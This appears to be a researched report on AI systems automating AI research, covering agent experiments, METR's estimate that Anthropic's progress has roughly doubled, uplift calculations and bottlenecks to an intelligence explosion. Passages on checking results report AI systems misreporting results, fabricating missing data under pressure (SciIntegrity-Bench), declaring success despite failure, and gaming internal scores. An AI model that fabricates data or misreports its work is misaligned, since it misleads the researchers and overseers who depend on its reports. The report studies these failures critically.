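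Nearly all of the survey's 1,250 papers study bounded self-improvement. Of these, 393 concern systems that improve while in use, 340 concern training on self-generated data or rewards, and 318 concern better evaluators. Only 139 are about automating research, and 60 cover theory and safety. The survey also ranks evaluators by reliability, from formal proof checkers down to a model's assessment of its own work, and finds that systems with more reliable evaluators have shown stronger self-improvement. Because the survey covers only published papers, it may miss the most advanced work inside AI companies.

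### Proposing hypotheses

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents proposed their own hypotheses about whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. People may one day face a similar problem in supervising systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the performance of the weak supervisor alone and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap. The agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, and their compute cost about 18,000 dollars.

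The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The agents also spent about ten times as long on the work as the two researchers, who put in about 80 hours between them if they worked full-time. The result therefore shows that many attempts can be very effective when each one gets a quick and reliable score, but it does not show that the agents' ideas were better than the researchers'. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so at least part of the gain probably depended on the specific conditions of their tests.

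Other projects have left the choice of hypothesis almost entirely to the AI system. The AI Scientist, described in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, generates an idea, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews it, at a cost of about 15 dollars per paper. In 2025, its creators submitted three papers by its second version for blind review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and they withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, had less success with a pipeline of six agents. Three of their four attempts failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth produced a paper accepted at a new venue that requires AI systems as first authors. Recurring faults included poor taste in experimental design and declaring success despite obvious failure.

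*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) points out that acceptance by a conference is weak evidence of research ability. NeurIPS, another leading conference, has twice had two committees independently review the same papers, and found that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. AI-written papers are also cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and report only the ones that get in.

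### Choosing directions

Kirgis and colleagues, from Princeton, Stanford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. They gave each question to an agent and asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect that a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing credits and web access.

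The agents did all the engineering without human help, apart from one bug in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the researchers' own early ideas. But when the first tests went badly, the agents abandoned promising ideas on the basis of small experiments with hand-picked or synthetic data, and moved on to narrower and less interesting ones.

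The agent working on personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no signal inside the model would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. AI reviewers repeatedly told both agents that their drafts were not good enough, but the agents added caveats when they should have started again. Each agent left more than half of its $3,000 budget unspent.

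Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely in the near future. To check whether the model or software explained the failure, they repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex, OpenAI's agent software. That agent found a better dataset but otherwise failed in much the same ways, and spent its whole budget in just over two days. Both companies have since released stronger models, which might do better. Still, the same agents succeeded at the engineering and failed at the research, so an agent that is good at engineering may not be good at research.

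Anthropic has tested a smaller kind of research judgement, choosing the next step. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a direction that turned out to be a detour. Claude models saw the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's idea or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

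Anthropic selected moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so these percentages do not mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. On another 127 moments, when the human's choice was strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. In a session with equal numbers of both kinds of moment, a model that scored 64 per cent on the first and 20 per cent on the second would win about 42 per cent overall. The real mix is unknown, and nobody tested whether the suggested steps would have worked. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence, because every model faced the same moments.

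Research judgement also includes deciding which ideas deserve resources. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models sometimes predicted more accurately than human experts which research ideas would work. SoundnessBench, a test covered by *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, gave less favourable results. It uses 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, along with human reviewers' ratings of their soundness. Twelve frontier models were consistently too optimistic about the proposals, and the benchmark's creators concluded that the models could not yet be relied on to screen ideas by themselves.

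Both tests start with a list of ideas someone else proposed. According to the survey, researchers also have to decide which questions to consider, and notice when a question is no longer worth answering even though work on it still scores well. The survey describes this as a separate problem from verification, and says better evaluators would not solve it. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers.

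### Checking results

AI systems can find many mistakes, including their own. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case because it was instructed to double-check their work. Anthropic estimates that its automated code reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. Partway through its run, A-Evolve-Training detected that some candidate models were reaching record scores on its internal measure without doing any better on the external one. It then began to treat such scores as evidence against a candidate.

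Pressure to produce a result can make AI systems much less reliable. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reports on SciIntegrity-Bench, which puts models in situations where the only honest answer is that the task has failed. Seven leading models acted dishonestly in 34.2 per cent of cases. When the necessary data were missing, all seven made some up and differed only in whether they disclosed it. Without explicit pressure to finish, the models still made up data but were much more likely to admit it.

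Such faults are hard to find in a finished paper. ResearchArena, another project in the survey, had coding agents carry out research from start to finish. When automated reviewers read only the manuscripts, the best agent's papers matched the average human submission to ICLR. Reviewers who also examined the code and data found this rating too generous. The AI reviewers in the Kirgis study raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but mostly returned a "weak reject" for papers the experts rejected outright. Both papers in that study were bad, so it can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

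An automatic score avoids some of these problems if the agent cannot tamper with it. *RSI-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of research steps taken from published papers, reruns the submitted code on data the agent has never seen instead of relying on the numbers the agent reports. Before scoring submissions, it disqualifies any that use forbidden information or exceed their budget. These precautions make it more likely that an improvement is real, but a high score can still come from a method that someone else invented. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) therefore scores agents' performance and also compares their methods with the range of possible algorithm designs.

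A good score also does not show that the method will work on a larger model, or that the problem was worth solving. How much this matters depends on what drives progress at the frontier. If progress comes mostly from the incremental scaling and fixing that Anthropic describes, which current agents do well, a few people with good research judgement could direct a great deal of automated work. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much on raising a well-defined score.

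## How much AI has sped up research inside the companies

AI systems now do much of the engineering in AI research, but the research as a whole has not necessarily sped up to match. Accounts of the speed-up tend to mix up four quantities. The first is the share of code written by AI, which doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. The second is output per researcher, and the factor by which AI raises it is called uplift. The third is the speed of algorithmic progress, or how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. The fourth is the speed of overall capability progress, or how fast the models themselves improve, which also depends on how fast training compute grows.

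A large speedup in coding can produce a much smaller speedup in overall AI progress. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The same work now takes 55 per cent of the time, so the researcher's output rises to about 1.8 times what it was. If the extra experiments have to wait for chips, progress in algorithmic efficiency speeds up by less than 1.8 times. Overall progress speeds up even less, because it also depends on larger training runs, and AI assistance doesn't make the chips for those arrive sooner.

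### What the companies report

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. A high AI share does not show that people write less code themselves. If Claude wrote exactly 80 per cent, the remaining fifth would still be 1.6 times as much code as a typical engineer merged in 2024.

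Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. But Kwa (2026), of METR, argues that it implies an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone. Kwa gets this result in several standard economic models by assuming that each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025. Others at METR disagree. The assumption about concision is doubtful, because writing a long program takes an AI system little more effort than writing a short one.

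In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. By its own measurements, the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't increase as fast as these measures, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

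OpenAI reported that its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, explains that this does not mean research is three times faster, because the figure measures how long the agents run, not how many discoveries or successful experiments they produce. An agent that spends six hours failing at a task adds more to the total than one that finishes a day's work in ten minutes.

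OpenAI followed this up in November with results that varied widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents working without help completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Inference code may therefore hold up a project that needs all three kinds of work, however quickly agents do the rest.

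Google DeepMind is the clearest case of a company that found no significant speed-up in its AI progress even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) describes the company's October report, in which its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more compute and organisational investment.

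Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in the broad sense, a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both can be true. AI may contribute a lot to each new model without making models improve faster than before, if its help is offset by problems getting harder. The company could also have sped up since October. But an interview is much weaker evidence than an index, so his remark does not overturn the October finding.

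### Why self-reports mislead

A randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025 still shapes how researchers treat claims about productivity. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes how 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had saved them 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer when they could use it.

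The AI tools in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed is more relevant. They thought they were working 1.25 times as fast as normal but were working at about 0.84 times their normal speed, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. If the fourfold uplift reported at Anthropic were overestimated by the same factor, the true uplift would be about 2.7 times, although there's no reason to expect the same error with better tools and different people.

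METR later tried to repeat the experiment and found that the spread of AI had made it harder to run. Some developers would not take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI, and others held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. The remaining tasks were therefore likely to be ones where AI helped less. METR concluded in February 2026 that developers were probably benefiting more from AI than a year earlier, but that its data were not reliable enough to estimate how much.

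AI tools can increase the speed of work more than its value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants reported a median threefold increase in speed from AI tools, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. One reason is that people take on less important tasks when those tasks take less time. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that greatly reduced one class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic lists them as work that would not otherwise have happened, so Claude did not save four years of planned work.

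Participants in the same survey thought AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during METR's trial. They may have been right, since they were different people from those in the trial and did different work. But their estimates for the past deserve no more trust than their estimates for the present, and METR gives several tentative reasons to doubt the size of both.

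Questions about "productivity" are also ambiguous. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offers a stricter definition called serial labour acceleration. A company has a fourfold acceleration if it would be equally happy to give up AI and have its technical staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings, thinking and writing. An engineer could truthfully report producing four times as much code and still fall far short of this standard. Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached it.

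Staff surveys can also give false reassurance. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used one to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find it hard to give calibrated answers. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion about risk, but only because of other evidence, such as its own evaluations of the model. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could substantially speed up research well before fully automating it.

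### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the speed of overall progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that relies on donations. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but does accept access to their models and free use of them.

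According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work lasted eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took roughly two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

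METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true multiple of 1.3 or 3. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most but not all of the team shared this judgement.

The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as the assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

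The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests this may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look larger than it was. The benchmarks are also becoming less useful because the newest models get nearly everything right.

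METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which put released and unreleased models on the same timeline. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace. The latest internal models make a lasting change more plausible and raise the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. METR saw these models' scores but did not request or receive access to the models.

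METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration in October 2026, and that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

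METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers described "signs of life". So far, most of the acceleration has come from AI helping people. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

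Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can examine the benchmark trend but not METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, so they cannot check the 80 per cent figure, which is the judgement of a small, informed team.

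Anthropic's earlier public statements had been more cautious than its private ones. Its public risk report of August 2026 said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said that this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the company had plausibly passed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

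### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have raised researchers' output by much more, and Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra separates the contribution of algorithms from that of training compute. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the overall pace means going from two units to four. Training compute still contributes one, so algorithms must contribute three, which makes algorithmic progress three times as fast as before. If algorithms used to provide two-thirds of progress, the same reasoning gives a speed-up of 2.5 times. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because both the total speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

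Algorithmic progress needs experimental compute as well as labour. Cotra uses a Cobb–Douglas formula, a standard tool in economics that multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power:

speed of algorithmic progress = constant × (labour)^0.5 × (experimental compute)^0.5

Labour and compute are raised to equal powers, so they matter equally. If experimental compute grows no faster than before, effective labour has to be multiplied by the square of the desired speed-up. Making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast therefore requires four to nine times as much effective labour.

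Small differences in METR's estimate become large at this point. The table assumes that algorithms and training compute previously contributed equally, and that AI labour caused all of each speed-up.

| Overall pace, compared with the old rate | Speed of algorithmic progress | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of what METR would find unsurprising) | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models included) | 1.8 | 3.2 |
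| 1.7 (AI's part alone) | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 2 (METR's central judgement) | 3 | 9 |
| 3 (high end of what METR would find unsurprising) | 5 | 25 |

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated the figure of 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by combining METR's doubled pace with its guess that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The uplift needed for a given speed-up also depends on the powers in the formula. If the power were two-thirds for labour and one-third for compute, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would take an uplift of about 5; with the powers reversed, it would take 27.

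Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute had offset the increasing difficulty. Staff numbers are still growing at roughly the old rate, so AI has to offset the rest. Cotra concludes that, after several months of faster progress, the necessary uplift is now perhaps tenfold, but could be substantially more or less.

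We can check this step with the growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues used, where algorithmic efficiency, research staff and compute each triple every year. If algorithmic progress becomes twice as fast, the uplift has to grow about ninefold a year to sustain that pace. An uplift that starts at 4 would reach 10 after five months, which matches Cotra's figure. But if algorithmic progress becomes three times as fast, the uplift starts at 9 and has to reach about 56 in the same five months, and nobody reports anything close to that. Either the acceleration due to AI is nearer the bottom of Cotra's range, or the difficulty of finding improvements is rising more slowly than these growth rates suggest.

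Cotra notes that a tenfold uplift agrees surprisingly well with what Anthropic's staff say. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. The polls add little to the derivation, because uplifts from about 3-fold to 25-fold are compatible with METR's range, and the staff may be overestimating, as the developers in the 2025 trial did.

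Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a bubble in which researchers think, read, type and talk ten times as fast as people outside. This would have a larger effect than employing ten times as many researchers, because extra people duplicate some of each other's work. In Jones's model with λ = 0.6, a company would need about 46 times as many researchers to get the same effect.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is reached when the pace of progress doubles, plausibly because of AI. Cotra believes METR's findings show that the company has crossed it, while Anthropic's stock-market filing says the company "may imminently meet" it. Neither a doubled pace nor a tenfold uplift shows that the acceleration is self-sustaining, which depends on how much more research each further gain in capability brings.

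### Separating AI's contribution from chips and staff

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but staff numbers and the compute that researchers use for experiments can grow at different rates from training compute. Suppose a company's acceleration would require nine times as much effective labour, and the company has also doubled its research staff beyond the usual growth. If the new staff are as good as the old and nobody duplicates work, AI has to account for a factor of 4.5 instead of 9. To separate these causes, a company would have to track experimental compute, staff numbers and algorithmic efficiency over the same months, in addition to its capability index.

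OpenAI's November follow-up shows one way to organise such records. Inputs include the use of agents, their cost relative to human labour and how researchers spend their time. A second group covers research activity and researchers' views of AI, and outputs include lines of code, experiments and a capability index. The cost of agents matters because they use chips that could have run experiments. Udinmwen reports that some researchers' agents cost up to 23,000 dollars a day. A company that spends this much may get more code and ideas but have less compute to test them.

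The timing of new internal models could help identify what is speeding up research. If AI is the cause, teams that use it heavily should speed up soon after a better model arrives, and teams that use it little should change less. If the cause is hiring or experimental compute, progress should follow changes in those instead. Companies could strengthen the comparison by randomly choosing which teams get a new model first and measuring improvements in algorithmic efficiency instead of asking people how productive they feel. Even this would miss some effects, because teams without the new model can still use ideas and tools from teams that have it.

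Comparing companies could also help, because their results differ. Google DeepMind found steady progress with AI writing most of its production code, while Anthropic appears to have doubled its pace. The difference could come from how much their researchers delegate, how good their internal models are, what else changed at each company, or how each index works. Outsiders would need comparable data from both companies to tell. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions in METR's assessment, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not provide the missing material, partly because it could speed up other AI developers (White, 2026). White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify.

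## What could slow or stop the loop

A feedback loop in AI research can run into limits even if AI systems become excellent researchers. They need chips for experiments and data for training, and each training run takes time. People may still have to do some of the tasks, and the AI systems' results may be unreliable. Each new model is also more complicated, which makes it harder to improve. METR saw no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic for the coming year, but most of these limits would matter more later, once AI systems did nearly all of the research.

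### Experimental compute

If AI labour grows a hundredfold while the number of chips stays fixed, the effect on research depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is high, a company can make up for scarce chips by designing experiments more carefully and running only the most informative ones, but when σ is low, it will have more good ideas than it can test.

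A standard formula that counts the two inputs equally is

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R is the amount of research, K is experimental compute and L is labour, all starting at 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas formula Cotra applied to Anthropic, R = K^½ × L^½, and 100 times the labour gives 10 times the research with compute unchanged. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and the same increase in labour gives 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 1.98 times the research.

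| Elasticity of substitution | Research with 100 times the labour | Research with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | no limit |
| 1 | 10 times | no limit |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* puts the ceiling in the third row at about 30. With that ceiling, progress could not accelerate forever, but research could still go far faster than it does today.

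Even without a ceiling, scarce compute weakens the loop. In the Cobb–Douglas case, the returns to research effort, r, are multiplied by labour's weight, because better software adds AI researchers but no chips. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill put that weight at about a third, based on how AI companies split their research spending between staff and compute. This lowers their central estimates of r from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, well below the threshold of 1.

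The usual reply is that better software also lets the company do more with the same chips. If an algorithm halves the compute needed for an experiment, the company can run twice as many experiments, as well as more AI researchers, and r returns to its full value. This holds if researchers can keep learning from experiments at a fixed level of capability, which need less compute as algorithms improve, but not if a useful experiment must always be a certain fraction of the size of the largest training run.

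*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, so if compute and labour are good substitutes, the companies should have bought a lot more compute per employee. Across 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with about 2.6 per cent more research compute per employee. This implies a σ of 2.58, high enough for a software intelligence explosion to be possible.

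Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its frontier models. As those models grew, each experiment became more expensive, even though computing became cheaper. This version gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without more experiments, and software progress could explode only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, which they consider fairly implausible.

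Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold, when they calculated the price of compute differently. They nonetheless describe the results as qualitatively similar. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, because nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier models.

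AI researchers might also avoid the problem by predicting large-scale results from small tests. Whitfill and Wu allow for such predictions but treat their accuracy as fixed. If AI systems became steadily better at making them, each chip would yield more information and the bottleneck would become less severe.

### Algorithms that depend on scale

Past progress in algorithms gives some evidence on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) began with an earlier estimate that training algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models, removed well-known improvements one at a time or together, and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same quality. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute. Even including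 published estimates for improvements they did not test, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

Much of the missing gain seems to come from algorithms whose advantage grows with compute. At small scales, the Transformer was several times more efficient than the LSTM, the older design it replaced. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that this advantage had grown to 352-fold by 2023 compute levels. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for balancing model size against training data, improved efficiency by a further factor of 3.7. Measured in logarithms, so that the factors add up, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers could reconstruct. All the other improvements together contributed a factor of about 2.6.

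If computing power stopped growing, a developer would keep the efficiency it already had, but the Transformer's advantage over older designs would stop widening. The gains that don't depend on scale total 2.6-fold over eleven years, or about 9 per cent a year. Gundlach and colleagues leave a further 6.5-fold gain unexplained. Even if none of that depended on scale, the combined rate would be about 29 per cent a year, far below the threefold yearly improvement that other researchers estimate. Measured progress in algorithms may therefore result partly from growing compute.

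Another breakthrough would still be possible with fixed compute. A developer with today's chips could use a new architecture at today's scale and get the whole benefit at once. Finding it might be harder, since an algorithm that performs best at large scale can look unremarkable, or even worse than its rivals, in a small test. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes research from the University of Chicago's XLab in which the improvements that helped most at scale also needed the most compute to find and validate.

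Gundlach and colleagues' largest models had 29 million parameters, so their figures for 2023 are long extrapolations that depend heavily on how the LSTM's performance is projected. They also left out reasoning models and reinforcement learning, where much of the recent progress has happened. A loop driven only by software might stall for lack of chips, but for now the companies running the loop are adding chips too. Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that much larger data centres would come into use in 2026, just as automated researchers arrived.

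### Data

An AI system that designs better training methods may still lack useful training data. Models trained on AI-written text can get worse with each generation, as rare facts drop out and small mistakes accumulate. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, this "model collapse" mostly affects models that train on their own unfiltered output. Developers avoid it by mixing in human data, using several different models as teachers, and removing duplicates and poor examples.

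In AI research, AI systems can generate much of their own training material. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where an employee of a frontier AI company described using internal AI tools to build around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than one person could have made alone. AI companies can also record their own researchers at work. They have much less data on other industries, so they might automate AI research and still lack what Toner and colleagues call "last-mile" data for medicine or manufacturing. Ball gives the example of robots, which may need recordings of human perception that no automated researcher can collect.

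The data bottleneck may therefore slow AI's effects elsewhere without slowing AI research itself. Most algorithmic progress may also let models learn more from the same data, which Cunningham and colleagues note is another reason to doubt that data will stop the loop. But if software progress has come from better data, as some researchers suspect, algorithms would contribute less than they do in the standard models.

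### Tasks that resist automation

Computer architects use Amdahl's law to describe how the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI did 90 per cent of research a hundred times as fast as people do, research as a whole would go only about 9 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could make it no more than 10 times as fast, because people would still have to do the remaining tenth. If the human share fell to 1 per cent, the limit would be 100 times.

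Whether this stops the loop depends on how quickly the human share shrinks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two effects of better AI technology. It lets the same chips do more of the work that AI can already do, and it reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share starts at 10 per cent and halves with each doubling of the technology level, the limit set by Amdahl's law rises from 10 to 20 to 40. If each doubling cuts the share by only 7 per cent, the limit rises to 10.7 after one doubling and takes ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, to reach 20. The model leaves out experimental compute, so it applies only if chips are not the bottleneck.

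Chan and colleagues conclude from indirect evidence that hard tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. But people's share of the work might not shrink at all. In Toner and colleagues' "expanding pie" model, people keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI systems cannot yet do, so research could move very fast and still depend on people.

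Choosing good ideas is the work most likely to stay human. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Fifteen distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the first to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI systems can already produce plenty of both. A doctoral student added that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, whereas machine-learning models tend to learn what is typical.

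Adding more labour may also bring smaller gains than expected, even in work that AI can do. Ball starts from an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a company's efficiency improves about fourfold a year. In theory, ten times as many researchers might raise this to fortyfold. Ball thinks that unlikely, because human researchers may already have been finding most of the practical gains. In that case, automation might only double the rate or raise it by a fifth.

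### The time experiments take

Jones's equation puts no limit on how much work can happen at once, so with enough AI researchers it would allow any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers have to wait for the result of one experiment before they can use it to design the next, and a new model cannot help until its training ends. If preparing a model takes three months and training it takes another three, eliminating the preparation only doubles the number of models a year.

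Forethought replies that more efficient algorithms can shorten both experiments and training runs. On the same chips, a fourfold gain in efficiency could cut a three-month run to a little over three weeks. But the developer would then get the same model sooner rather than a better one. To train a better model in less time, it has to split each efficiency gain between capability and speed. Training time therefore slows progress less than a fixed delay would, but shortening it uses up some of the gains that would otherwise make the next model smarter.

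### Unreliable and dishonest AI researchers

Mistakes do more damage when thousands of agents are producing results. Suppose they propose 100 changes to a training recipe, of which 10 help. A check that passes every good change and catches 90 per cent of the bad ones still lets through 9 bad changes along with the 10 good ones. The company can test all 19 again at larger scale, but that uses experimental compute, and a bad change that gets through may make every later experiment harder to interpret.

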